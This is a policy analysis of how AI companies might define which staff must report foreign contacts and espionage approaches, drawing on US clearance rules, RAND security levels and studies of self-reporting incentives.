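Two weeks later he writes to her personal address, and they begin to correspond every few days. The contact is now recurring, and he has mentioned growing up in Porto, so the first and third criteria are met. The second depends on what she writes. She still does not have to report the exchange under this test if she sends only comments on published papers, but she does once she tells him that her marriage is ending or that she is short of money. The rule has no grace period, so she should then file a report as soon as possible.

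Their continuing correspondence would also be reportable if she grew fond of him, or felt indebted because he had found her brother a job, even if she had kept her private life out of the letters. If he asked about classified work, she would have to report attempted elicitation, whatever his nationality.

The three criteria depend on the employee knowing that the other person is foreign, so they miss a foreign agent who passes as an American and an American who works for a foreign intelligence service. The separate rule on suspicious contacts covers both, but only after the person does something that makes the employee or the company suspicious.

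An AI company would have to adjust the test to cover algorithmic secrets. The criterion about private information concerns facts about the employee's own life, so a researcher could explain an unpublished training method to the academic without meeting that criterion. The company would need another trigger for reporting, such as any discussion of unpublished work.

### Who must report an approach?

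Government employees have a wider duty to report approaches than to report friends. Presidential Decision Directive NSC-12, *Security Awareness and Reporting of Foreign Contacts*, was issued in August 1993. According to a government summary, it requires government employees to report any contact, with a person of any nationality, in which someone seeks unauthorized access to classified "or otherwise sensitive" information. They must also report if they fear that a foreign entity is trying to exploit them. The summary does not limit either duty to people with clearances.

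The Defense Department applies the same principle to its own workforce. PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998), a review by a Defense Department research center, describes a 1996 directive that required all department employees to report people or events that could pose a threat. Aftergood's *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* (2011) says a new version issued that year in effect made informants of millions of military and civilian staff, who could be punished for failing to report. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a training aid, still cites the directive as the source of the duty.

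Sandia also requires its whole workforce to report the events on its list, generally within two working days, except for highlighted items that apply only to people who hold or are seeking a clearance. Uncleared employees therefore have reporting duties, but because of the exceptions, some items about contacts, or even about approaches, may not apply to them. Sandia's list is good evidence that a laboratory can combine duties for all staff with extra ones for cleared staff, but NSC-12 is better evidence that reporting approaches belongs among the duties for all staff.

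Among government employees, then, the duty to report suspicious approaches applies broadly, while the duty to report routine contacts applies to fewer people. The distinction is less clear for contractors. According to the NSC-12 summary, contractors must report anyone's attempt to obtain classified information or compromise a cleared employee, but the rule on contacts with foreign intelligence officers covers only cleared staff. AI companies are private employers, so the contractor rules are the closer comparison, and they give weaker support for requiring every employee to report an approach.

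The government once required ordinary employees to report some routine contacts. The White House's *Reporting Hostile Contacts and Security Awareness* (1985) told agencies to require reports of any contact with nationals of the Soviet Union, the Soviet bloc and other countries that each agency chose in coordination with the FBI. The summary of NSC-12 does not list any such countries. SEAD 3 later covered contacts from every foreign country but applied only to people with clearances or sensitive positions.

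Privacy concerns may partly explain why the rules treat friendships differently from approaches. The 1985 directive told agencies to avoid intruding on employees' privacy or freedom of association, and PERSEREC's account of NSC-12 describes the same concern. Employees who report an approach mainly describe a stranger's conduct, while routine reports require them to describe their own friendships.

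A duty to report routine contacts could also give an earlier warning than a duty to report only approaches. According to the NSC-12 summary, intelligence services almost never try to recruit someone without long planning and assessment, and by the time they make the request, the target probably senses that something is wrong. Someone who must report only approaches may therefore give no warning until after months of apparently ordinary friendship. It is reasonable to want the earlier warning from people who could give away a great deal, and to accept the later one from everyone else.

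None of this shows that the wide duty works. PERSEREC's researchers studied security awareness programs at 31 agencies, observed 61 briefings and surveyed 1,401 people who had attended one. Three-quarters of respondents rated their briefers above average or better. But the researchers could not measure whether any briefing protected information or deterred a spy, and they let agencies choose which briefings they observed. Their expert reviewers also found that many training materials did not clearly explain what to look for, or how and when to report it. An employee with no clearance and little training might have a duty to report and still not recognize when it applied.

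### The burden of routine reports

The government found SEAD 3's requirement to report unofficial foreign travel hard to apply even to cleared staff. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* explains that contractors had over one million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, and that entering thousands of personal trips one at a time would burden travelers and security staff. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2021) postponed travel reporting, which began a year late, on August 24, 2022. DCSA used the time to build a tool that lets companies upload many trips together, at least every 30 days.

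The Department of Defense had estimated in advance that the new rule would affect 543,462 contractor employees with Secret clearances. It assumed they would take an average of 0.89 foreign trips each per year, which would produce 483,681 reports. At half an hour per report, including any travel briefing, the employees' time would cost $16.81 million a year, or about $35 per report.

That estimate is rough. The department got the figure of 0.89 by dividing the number of travel requests its own staff filed in 2019 by the number of travelers. It then applied that figure to everyone with a Secret clearance, including those who never leave the country, so the total may well be too high. But the list of costs to the government omits the cost of the officials who must analyze the reports. For a company with a small security team, reading the reports could be the larger expense.

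The delay applied only to travel reporting. Contractors still had to start reporting foreign contacts on the original date, August 24, 2021, and DCSA began checking their compliance with SEAD 3 in March 2022. The same workforce could apparently start reporting contacts on time, even though travel reporting needed a year's delay and new software. The kind of event that triggers a report therefore seems to matter as much as the number of people covered. However, DCSA does not say how many contact reports it received, so the on-time start could mean that the duty was manageable or that many people did not file.

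### Where a private company differs

Government agencies can investigate the reports they receive. Officials can check a name against intelligence files, and contractors have an assigned DCSA counterintelligence agent to call. *Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 executive order, lets investigators use an employee's consent to obtain credit reports and foreign travel records in certain cases, such as when there is credible information that the employee has taken on excessive debt. An AI company that learned of the Portuguese academic could question its researcher, search public sources and perhaps call the FBI, but it usually couldn't find out whether he was a known intelligence officer. Because the company can do so little with a routine report, it has less reason to require one from an employee who has no access to anything valuable.

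The government also classifies information under uniform rules, which an executive order sets for the whole executive branch. The agency that awards a classified contract identifies which information needs protection, so the contractor does not have to decide for itself whom the reporting duty covers. AI companies, by contrast, label their own secrets, so one company might require an engineer to disclose her friendships while another would not, even if she knew the same things at both.

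Clearances go almost entirely to US citizens, while many researchers at AI companies are citizens of other countries. The government's contact rule would be far more burdensome for these researchers than for the typical clearance holder, even if a company applied it only to the few people who handle weights.

Finally, the government's rules have legal force. A person who loses eligibility for classified work loses it with every contractor, whereas an engineer dismissed by one AI company may find work at a competitor. People must also report again to each new employer. According to the post on the reporting threshold, an appeal board upheld a clearance denial in 2024 partly because the person had reported to a previous employer but not to the new one.

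The regulation also cites court decisions under which a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report to the government that the rules or its contract require. An AI company that voluntarily told the FBI about an engineer's suspicious friend could not rely on that protection, because no such rule required the report. It might have other defenses, but its lawyers would have good reason to be cautious about collecting staff members' accusations against one another.

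## How would a company decide who has access?

A company that adopted a narrow duty would have to decide for itself what to protect and who may see it. The duty would then apply to everyone whose access permissions include the protected material. For example, if every employee can open a document describing a secret training method, a duty limited to staff with access to algorithmic secrets would cover every employee.

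A company can more easily determine who has access to model weights than who knows algorithmic secrets. If it keeps the weights on a few servers, it can log every attempt to read or copy them and list everyone whose account has permission. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the systems that need direct access to weights into "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and isolated from the rest of the research network. Training and fine-tuning would happen inside the enclaves, while other research could continue outside. The company would then have fewer people to list, because many researchers would never need permission to access the weights.

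The company still has to define access to weights. Staff who chat with an unreleased model are using its weights but cannot copy them directly. In theory, someone could infer the weights from enough of the model's answers. Researchers have extracted a small part of some OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that experts disagree widely about how plausible such attacks are. A sensible rule would count people who can read, copy or move the weight files, or let someone else do so, and leave out people who can only ask the model questions. Otherwise the narrow duty would cover most of the company again.

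Access to algorithmic secrets is much harder to track. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documentation and in the memory of the people who developed it. Copies also build up in chat logs, on laptops, in abandoned code and in drafts of conference talks. Many techniques are useful only once engineers outside the research team apply them, so the company cannot restrict them to their inventors. A list of accounts that can open the main repository is a reasonable start, but it leaves out people who learned a technique some other way. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model, so the people who look after them may be able to learn secrets without being on any list for secrets.

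### Turning access into a list

If a research team writes up a cheaper way to train a model, a company at RAND's level 3 first gives the document a sensitivity label, based on the commercial harm and security risks that disclosure would cause. The company uses the label to help decide which compartment the document belongs in, who must approve access and what extra protection it needs.

Each compartment has an authorization list that names people and specifies what each may do. Someone has to approve and document every change, including temporary exceptions, and the company regularly checks the list against its computer permissions and door locks.

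Software then sets permissions from the list. When an administrator adds a name, that person's account gains access to every connected system that holds the compartment's material, and removing the name ends that access. Without this link, the official list and the servers' actual permissions would increasingly differ as people changed teams, and a narrow duty would have to cover anyone who was on the list or had access.

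A company could easily connect its authorization lists to relationship disclosure, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not make this connection. When the company adds an employee to a list, giving them access to the files, it could also send them the reporting rules to sign. The RAND researchers are inconsistent about when a company needs the lists. Their overview includes them at level 2, but their detailed benchmark introduces them at level 3.

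Compartments limit how much each person knows, but they don't necessarily limit how many people know something sensitive. The RAND report suggests boundaries such as one between new model designs and methods of processing training data, or between existing capabilities and future research directions. If a company divided all its research this way, nearly every researcher would be in some compartment, and a duty that applied to members of any compartment would cover nearly the whole research staff. To cover fewer people, the company would have to apply the duty only to members of the compartments with the highest label.

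### Dr. Chen and the training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND illustrate their levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has developed a recipe for training models to a given level of ability with far less computing power than competitors use, which saves hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen, who works on the data curation team, is helping decide what data to prioritize next and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. The researchers use her request to work out what an attacker could steal at each level, but it also raises the question of when she would become covered staff.

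In the starting case, FrontierOrg has no compartments. Chen messages a colleague, who pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can see. Chen downloads it to her laptop. A reporting duty limited to staff with access would apply to her and everyone else in the channel, including people with no use for the recipe. FrontierOrg could not enforce the duty with much confidence, because it keeps no record of who read or copied the document.

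At level 1, the company has good ordinary security, with single sign-on and encrypted, logged communications, but any authenticated employee can still read any secret. Chen opens the training team's repository and reads the recipe. She is covered, and so is an accountant who has never heard of the recipe, because he could have read it too. The narrow duty therefore covers practically everyone at the company. FrontierOrg could make the list much shorter by using its logs to cover only the people who had actually opened the recipe. But those people would come under the duty only after they had seen the secret, so a recruiter could ask the accountant to open the recipe before he had any duty to report the contact.

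At level 2, only the training team and people with an explicit need can open the repository. Chen asks her manager, who asks the training team's lead, who sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. She has not seen the recipe, so she has no reason to report contacts because of it. But this depends on the lead's judgment. A more generous lead might have forwarded the whole document, and no formal system would have added Chen to a list of people with access.

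At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, and Chen's team works in another, SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner authorizes a transfer, and a researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Chen never sees an ALPINE document and is not on ALPINE's authorization list.

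Chen does appear on SUMMIT's list. RAND's definition of algorithmic secrets includes new methods of cleaning or curating data at scale, which is presumably what SUMMIT protects, so the duty may cover her because of her own team's work. She would be exempt only if FrontierOrg limits the duty to its most sensitive compartments and SUMMIT is not one of them. The sanitized summary also needs its own label. A competitor might pay well to learn which data makes a cheap recipe work, so the company should judge what the summary reveals and not assume that sanitizing it made it harmless.

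RAND's relationship disclosure begins at Level 4. Two ALPINE members must now approve Chen's request, her copy of the summary carries a unique marker, and software tags any document she writes that draws on it. These measures let FrontierOrg see where material derived from ALPINE has gone and extend the duty to people who have collected a lot of it, but they don't change whether the duty covers Chen.

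At level 5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may see details of the exchange but not its technical content, two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, and a security officer reviews it. FrontierOrg has narrowed technical access about as far as it can. But the administrators presumably know which people hold which secrets, and the security officer reads material passing between compartments. A careful company would want contact reports from them as well, even if none of them can train a model.

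### Permission, knowledge and possible damage

A company could define covered staff by what they currently have permission to access, what they know, or what damage they could do. Permission is the easiest test to apply because computer systems already record it, and employees can check their own status. Knowledge suits algorithmic secrets better, since a spy can get a technique from anyone who remembers it, but no system records what people remember. A damage test, like the government's test for a "sensitive position", also covers staff who could let a thief in without knowing any secrets, but it can apply to almost any job.

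The tests give different answers for many of the people a company would find hard to classify.

| Person | Current permission | Knowledge | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher in the compartment | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Administrator of the login system | Only if granting access counts as having it | Usually not covered | Covered |
| Executive who hears results but not methods | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if able to demand access |
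| Assistant who manages a covered executive's inbox | Only if delegated access counts | Depends on what arrives | Probably covered |
| Cloud provider's engineer | Often missing from the company's records | Usually not covered | Covered in principle |
| Colleague who overhears a method | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the method |
| Person awaiting access | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered yet |
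| Researcher who has left the compartment | Not covered | Covered | Covered while the secret has value |

For weights, the company can rely mostly on who currently has permission to access the files. Nobody can memorize billions of numbers, so a person who loses access and has made no copy retains little of the weights. For secrets, the company also needs a rule that accounts for what people remember. In both cases, it should add a short list of jobs whose holders could give someone else access. This combination is more complicated than a single test, but it settles most of the cases in the table without applying the duties to the whole company.

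System administrators belong on the list if they can read protected material or grant access to it. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to give administrators special rights only for a particular task and then withdraw them automatically. If the duty applied only to people who currently hold those rights, an administrator might be covered and then exempt within the same day. The company should therefore count anyone eligible to request them. At level 4, the operating system is supposed to stop even privileged users in one compartment from reading another's files, so the company could list fewer administrators for each compartment.

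The same reasoning applies to security staff. Investigators who read employees' monitored messages and people who edit the authorization lists should be covered, but a guard who only checks badges in the lobby need not be.

An executive's rank should not decide whether the duty covers them. A finance chief who hears that a new method halves the cost of training does not know the method. But the RAND researchers list slideshows for leadership among the places where secrets are found, so the duty should cover executives who attend the technical briefings or can order an exception for themselves. An assistant who manages such an executive's inbox may be able to read whatever arrives there, but a list of who has permission to open the compartment's files could easily miss her because the access is in the executive's name.

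Software can create the same problem. An AI coding assistant that can search the whole codebase might show a programmer code from a repository she cannot open herself. Giving the tool only the permissions of the person using it would be better than extending the reporting duty to everyone who uses it.

Contractors who can open the same files as employees should have the same duty, and the company can write it into their contracts. Staff at outside providers are harder to cover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list security tools that can read the codebase, chat and collaboration services, and cloud providers that hold research code. An AI company usually cannot discipline another firm's engineer and may not know who the engineer is. It can encrypt what the provider holds and ask the provider to run its own reporting program for staff who could reach the material. Whether the provider agrees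 depends on the AI company's bargaining power, and a small developer that rents servers from a much larger company may not have much.

No company can list in advance the people who will overhear something. The RAND report cites a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. The experiment did not concern AI methods, which a passerby may not understand, but it suggests that offices often leave sensitive information in view. File permissions don't protect conversations either. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers see the alleged recording attempt at OpenAI as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls could keep people out of a meeting,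 but a hidden recorder would still pick up whatever the authorized people said.

A company could treat each overheard secret as a security incident, because covering everyone within earshot would defeat the purpose of a narrow duty. If an employee on another team overheard an unreleased method, she would tell security, who would decide whether she had learned enough to be useful to a competitor. If she had, they would add her by name to the list of staff the duty covers.

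People awaiting access should report their contacts from the day they are nominated, as applicants for security clearances do, so that the company can use their reports when deciding whether to grant access. Employees who only hope to join a sensitive team should not have to report.

The permission list is not enough, most clearly because it omits people who have left a compartment but still know its secrets. The company should keep a separate record of past members and continue their duty for as long as the secret is worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period a secret's "shelf life" and say that it may last weeks or years. A manager could set an end date when a researcher leaves the compartment, and bring it forward if someone publishes the method. Without end dates, the covered group would keep growing as people changed teams, because past members would never come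 off the record.

Former employees are a bigger gap. They take knowledge with them, and the RAND researchers point out that they may not recognize it as proprietary. A company can remind them of their nondisclosure agreements when they leave, but it is hard to see how it would enforce a requirement that a person who now works for a competitor keep reporting her friendships.

### Protecting the list of covered staff

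A list of covered staff would be very useful to a spy, who might otherwise spend months befriending parents at a playground to find out which of them had access to model weights or algorithmic secrets. If the list also showed each person's compartments, the spy would know whom to approach for a particular secret.

RAND's benchmark protects part of this information. Compartments have codewords that reveal nothing about their contents, and only authorized people may see which codeword goes with which secret. But a narrow duty would spread the names of covered staff to more teams. Human resources would need to know who must sign the agreement, and the training team would need to know whom to invite. The security team would need to know who has failed to report. If the company bought reporting software, the vendor might also have a copy of the names.

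The company could store the list of staff who must report separately from the reasons they are on it. A clerk who sends reminders needs to know that Chen must report, but not that she works in SUMMIT or what SUMMIT is. The security officer who reads her report needs some idea of her work, because a new friend at a data-processing startup matters more if she curates data. Few people should be able to see both the list and the reasons, and the company should log each time someone does.

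Even if the company keeps the list secret, everyday office activity could reveal who is on it. A calendar entry for a contact-reporting briefing would identify everyone invited, and a researcher who complains about the form at lunch might identify themselves. Outsiders can also guess many of the names from published papers and online job profiles. Secrecy will probably hide an administrator or assistant better than a famous researcher, but this is still useful because the administrator may be an easier target.

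### Tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI has reportedly used a system much like these compartments. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* relayed a Financial Times account, based on unnamed people close to the company, of a practice called "tenting". Only team members "read into" a project could see its information, and the separation covered code, data and conversations between teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, drawing on the same account, gives the example of o1, codenamed Strawberry. Staff working on the model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

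A rule against discussing a project with people outside it matters for a narrow contact-reporting duty because, if people follow it, the list of those read into the project is a fair guide to who knows its secrets as well as who can open its files. A company could start the duty on the day it reads someone in. Neither account links tenting to such a duty or gives the number of people in any tent.

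The practice also made collaboration between teams harder and slowed work down, according to SiliconANGLE. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though over time the company gave more people access to what they needed without giving them the rest. All-or-nothing access is bad for a narrow duty as well as for productivity, because an engineer who needs one fact about a project has to learn all of it, and becomes covered staff for a fact that Dr. Chen could have got in a summary. Finer divisions would keep more people off the list, but someone has to write the summaries and approve the exceptions.

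Reuters' sources and OpenAI disagree about how much staff can see in the company's shared code repository, which makes it less clear how much the tents cover. Both sides could be right if tents protect the most important projects and ordinary permissions apply to the rest. In that case, a duty limited to people on the tent lists would miss others who could read useful techniques in the shared code, while a duty covering everyone with repository access would include a large part of the engineering staff.

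### How many people would a company count?

In their April 2026 letters to nine companies, Senators Grassley and Banks asked about Chinese nationals and also how many people in total had "direct or indirect privileged access" to weights or related assets, and how that total had changed over time, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Any company with a narrow duty would need to know that total. The senators also asked which roles the companies considered most sensitive, and what screening and monitoring applied to them.

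The letter does not define "indirect" access. Suppose 40 people at a company can copy the weights, and another 600 can change software that runs on the same servers. The company could honestly answer 40 or 640, and its narrow duty could cover either group. It is good that the question also covers change over time, because a rising number would mean the duty was widening even though no one had rewritten the policy.

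The senators asked for headcounts only for access to model weights and closely related assets. Their letter also mentions "other sensitive insights", but it doesn't ask how many people know them. A company could therefore answer in full without working out who knows its training methods, which is harder than listing who has access to the weights.

The text on Banks's site gives a deadline of May 26 for answers, although Axios reported May 20. No company's answer appears to be public. Some companies may have replied privately, so the lack of public answers is not evidence that they could not produce a number.

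In October 2026, Banks urged the Pentagon to get information from leading developers about which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. A bill that he and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29 would require developers with large Pentagon contracts to describe their personnel vetting and access controls when they bid, and to recertify the information at least every 90 days, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains. The bill is not law, and as described it would have companies report their own policies, so each could still decide what counts as access.

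## Does the wish to keep access make people report?

One argument for limiting the duty to staff with access to model weights or secret training methods is that they have a reason to comply that other employees lack. Some of the most interesting work at the company depends on this access. If an engineer can keep it only by reporting her contacts, she risks losing something she values when she hides one. A receptionist has no such access to lose, so the company can threaten him only with ordinary discipline.

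The US government makes much the same argument to people with clearances. DCSA's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* tells them it is better to report a problem than to have someone discover it. According to ClearanceJobs' *Self Reporting Potential Security Clearance Issues* (2011), silence makes the original problem worse.

But an honest report can also cost someone their access. An engineer deciding whether to mention a new friend has to weigh that risk against the risk of getting caught, and the more she values her access, the more both risks matter to her. (A determined spy will not report whatever the terms, so the argument concerns honest people who are reluctant.)

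### When the threat of losing access works

A little arithmetic shows when the argument holds. The model here is only an illustration, with invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, and none of the studies discussed below uses it. Suppose an engineer has a foreign friend she is supposed to report:

- V is the value to her of keeping her access.
- S is the other penalties for concealment, such as a reprimand or a lost bonus.
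- c is the trouble of reporting, including any embarrassment.
- d is the chance that the company finds out about a contact she concealed.
- r is the chance that an honest report costs her the access.

If she reports, her expected loss is c + rV. If she conceals the friendship, it is d(V + S), assuming that the company removes the access of everyone it catches. She reports when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

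(d − r)V + dS > c

The table sets S at 20 and c at 2 throughout.

| Situation | V | d | r | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports rarely cost access | 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 19 | Report |
| Honest reports often cost access | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −6 | Conceal |
| Reports rarely cost access, which is worth twice as much | 200 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 34 | Report |
| Reports often cost access, which is worth twice as much | 200 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −16 | Conceal |
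| Employee with no sensitive access | 0 | 0.2 | – | 4 | Report |
| Company seldom finds out | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | Conceal |

More valuable access encourages reporting only when d exceeds r. When r is higher, the engineers who most want to keep their access have the strongest reason to stay silent.

The employee with no sensitive access also reports. He has no such access to lose by being honest, and a modest chance of a reprimand outweighs the trouble of filling in a form. This weakens the argument for a narrow duty, because ordinary discipline may be enough to make people outside the compartments report.

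The last row may be the most realistic for an AI company, which lacks the government's means of checking and may never learn of the friendship unless someone mentions it.

The model is crude. The engineer acts on her own estimates of d and r, which may both be badly wrong. If the company forgives some of the people it catches, concealment is more attractive than the table shows. The model also leaves out anything she gains by reporting, such as help with an acquaintance who has begun to worry her or the satisfaction of keeping her agreement.

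### What people with clearances do

Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, spoke to security and management staff at 20 US government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. The managers thought people reported themselves most often, supervisors reported their staff much less, and coworkers reported each other least.

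That order fits the incentive argument. Someone who hides her own debts risks her clearance, while someone who keeps quiet about a colleague's debts risks much less. But people also know far more about their own lives than about anyone else's, which would produce the same order. The agencies had no precise counts, so nobody could say what share of reportable events people reported.

The focus groups gave other reasons for silence. Supervisors and employees said they would report a real threat, but they often could not see how a colleague's personal troubles affected national security. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe the colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy spy, who saw him copying a sensitive communications line and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none of them reported it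 before his arrest. A stronger wish to keep their own clearances would not have helped much, because they did not think they had anything to report.

PERSEREC, the Defense Department research center, later tried to measure how much goes unreported. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) checked whether serious events already in the department's records had a matching report in its security database. The events included alleged sexual assaults, criminal investigations, positive drug tests and arrests, and involved about 200,000 people, most of them in the military. Between 65 and 99 percent had no matching report, depending on the kind of event and how strictly the researchers matched the records.

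Those figures do not show how often people with clearances report their foreign contacts, which remains unknown. A missing report might not mean that the person hid something, because a supervisor or security manager could be at fault. For example, the laboratory sends positive drug tests straight to the person's command, yet about 91 percent had no matching report six months later. The researchers also could not count unreported foreign roommates or blackmail, because no database records them.

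The study is more useful as evidence about d. People who conceal something lose their access only if the facts reach someone who can take it away, and in this study the people who knew the facts often didn't pass them on. The threat of discovery may therefore be weaker than the rules suggest. The penalties may be weak too. The Defense Department's Office of People Analytics (OPA) summarizes the views of experts, some of whom thought the department did too little to hold people accountable for failing to report. An AI company with one small security team might do better than a department with security managers at thousands of sites, some of whom do the job alongside other work.

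### How often does an honest report cost access?

The US government does not appear to publish how often people lose a clearance after disclosing a foreign tie. The available figures cover related questions.

*Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations* (Jaros, Tadle and colleagues, 2017) analyzed all 295,674 incident reports in the Defense Department's security database from October 2009 to September 2015. Security managers immediately suspended the person's access in 25 percent of cases. By the time of the study, 17 percent of cases had ended unfavorably and 22 percent favorably. Officials had closed half without a formal decision, and most of the rest were still open.

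Using 25 percent as r in the model would be a mistake. The data combine self-reports with reports from supervisors and coworkers. Most cases concerned personal conduct, crime, drugs or alcohol, and only 2 percent involved foreign influence. Many ordinary contact reports probably never become incident reports.

Even so, more reports in the study led to an immediate suspension than had ended unfavorably, so a person could lose access for a while and still be cleared. The median closed case took 118 days, and many people with suspended access spend the wait on administrative leave. Four months away from a fast-moving research project could be a serious loss for an engineer, even if she got her access back.

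Figures on final denials look more reassuring but are hard to use. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases that the Defense Department closed in fiscal 2021, or about 0.2 percent, but those cases include other kinds of checks as well as clearances. In a set of 486 contractor denials from 2017, officials cited foreign influence in 33 and financial problems in 378. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials for the First Quarter of 2018* reports that foreign influence also figured in 21 of the 150 appeals that the department's hearings office heard in early 2018.

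None of these figures includes the number of people who disclosed foreign ties and kept their clearances. An honest person would have good reason to be afraid if the 33 denials came from 100 disclosures, but almost none if they came from 100,000. Some people are denied clearances because of foreign ties. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, administrative judge Harvey (2026) denied a clearance in July 2026 to someone who had applied more than eighteen months earlier, because concerns about foreign influence remained.

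Staff may think reporting puts their access at much greater risk than the official figures suggest. Jones cites about 47,000 Defense Department clearance decisions between 2012 and 2018 that involved psychological issues. Less than 1 percent ended in denial or revocation, 12 of them on psychological grounds alone and another 380 where there were also other concerns. Yet several security managers told Jaros and colleagues that employees feared losing their clearances, and possibly their jobs, if they reported a mental health problem.

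The employees were not necessarily irrational. In the incident reports that Jaros and colleagues studied, 22 percent of the mental health cases ended unfavorably. The two sources presumably define a bad outcome differently, since the incident reports alone contain about ten times as many bad outcomes as the other source. An employee who looked up her chances could find either number, and an AI company with a new reporting duty would have no record to show its staff.

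### Pilots and their medical certificates

Airline pilots face a harsher version of the same choice. They need a medical certificate to fly, and they can lose it if they answer honestly about anxiety or depression. After the Germanwings crash of 2015, investigators found that the copilot had severe depression and had not told the airline.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,220 replies to an anonymous online questionnaire sent to members of the main French pilots' union in autumn 2022. Twenty-eight percent did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and 54 percent said they would report such symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer. Many pilots skipped these questions, and among those who answered, the shares were 36 and 78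 percent.

The pilots with the most to report were the least willing to report it. Among those whose scores indicated an anxiety disorder, 83 of the 122 who answered (68%) were unwilling to tell the medical examiner, compared with 184 of the 693 with no anxiety symptoms (27%). Some of that gap is inevitable, because healthy pilots have little to hide. But it is still a problem for the examiner, who needs to hear from the first group.

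North American surveys found similar behavior. In the *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, 56 percent of 3,765 US pilots said they had avoided health care because they feared losing their flying status. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* found that 72 percent of 264 military pilots, apparently from the same survey, had avoided care and 42.5 percent had withheld information at a medical screening. The participants were volunteers recruited online, so pilots with a grievance about the system may be overrepresented.

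Many of these pilots avoided seeing a doctor so that they would have no diagnosis to declare. An engineer could similarly avoid having a contact to report by never asking where a friend comes from, because DCSA's test covers only people an employee knows to be foreign.

Pilots are probably more secretive than AI staff would be. A pilot who loses the certificate can't fly for any airline, while an engineer who loses access can try a competitor. Under European rules, anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending a pilot's certificate, but a foreign friend need not disqualify anyone from working on model weights. An AI company can therefore set r much lower than aviation regulators do. However, a contact report exposes a friend's private life as well as the employee's own, and some people may find that harder than discussing their health.

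*Pilots and athletes* (Foster, D'Lauro and Johnson, 2019), a study of US Air Force Academy cadets, comes closest to testing the model. The 2,504 cadets imagined having a concussion that nobody else knew about. They rated how likely they would be to tell medical staff on a scale from 1 to 9, and also how much they expected to lose and gain by telling them. Those two expectations alone explained half of the variation in how likely cadets said they were to report. Cadets who hoped to become pilots were mainly worried about damage to their Air Force careers.

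So people seem to weigh the consequences of disclosure. But 64 percent of the cadets who answered chose a number above the midpoint, even though d is close to zero in this scenario and the model would predict that almost everyone stays silent. Expected rewards also predicted their answers more strongly than expected downsides did. A company that relies only on the threat of lost access may therefore neglect the more effective motive.

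There are reasons to discount the result for AI staff. Reporting a concussion leads to treatment, while a routine contact report may bring the employee no benefit. Promising honesty on an anonymous form is also easier than being honest when a career is at stake. The cadets rated their own likelihood of reporting at 6.1 on average, but the average cadet's at only 4.9.

### Making it safe to report

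To make the incentive work, a company should start by lowering r, because raising d means watching its staff more closely. It could promise that a prompt and honest report will never lead to discipline, a worse performance review or a lost promotion. RAND's level 2 reporting channel already protects staff from reprisal, and the same protection should apply when employees report on themselves.

The company can't promise that her access will never change, because it would be reckless to do nothing if she reported that her new partner works for a foreign intelligence service. But it can reduce what she loses. Suppose she keeps her pay and grade and gets comparable work during any review, so that losing access after an honest report counts as a loss of 20 instead of 100. Even if r is 0.3, her expected loss is now 8 if she reports and 24 if she conceals, so she reports. This may be easier to deliver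 than a very low r, because the security team stays free to act on what it learns.

Someone who has hidden a friendship for six months has little reason to confess if the company punishes a late report as severely as concealment. But if late reports carry no penalty, people will put off reporting. A reasonable compromise is a mild penalty for reporting late and a much heavier one for being caught hiding a contact. When the duty first takes effect, staff should also have a few weeks to report existing contacts without penalty.

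The employee's manager should not review her report. A manager who controls her pay and projects might hold a friendship against her, or might withhold the report to keep a valuable engineer at work. The missing reports of positive drug tests suggest that the second danger is real. Dickerhoof and colleagues call military commanders "a critical point of failure" in reporting drug use. A security officer outside the research teams could read the report instead and tell the manager only if the employee's access has to change.

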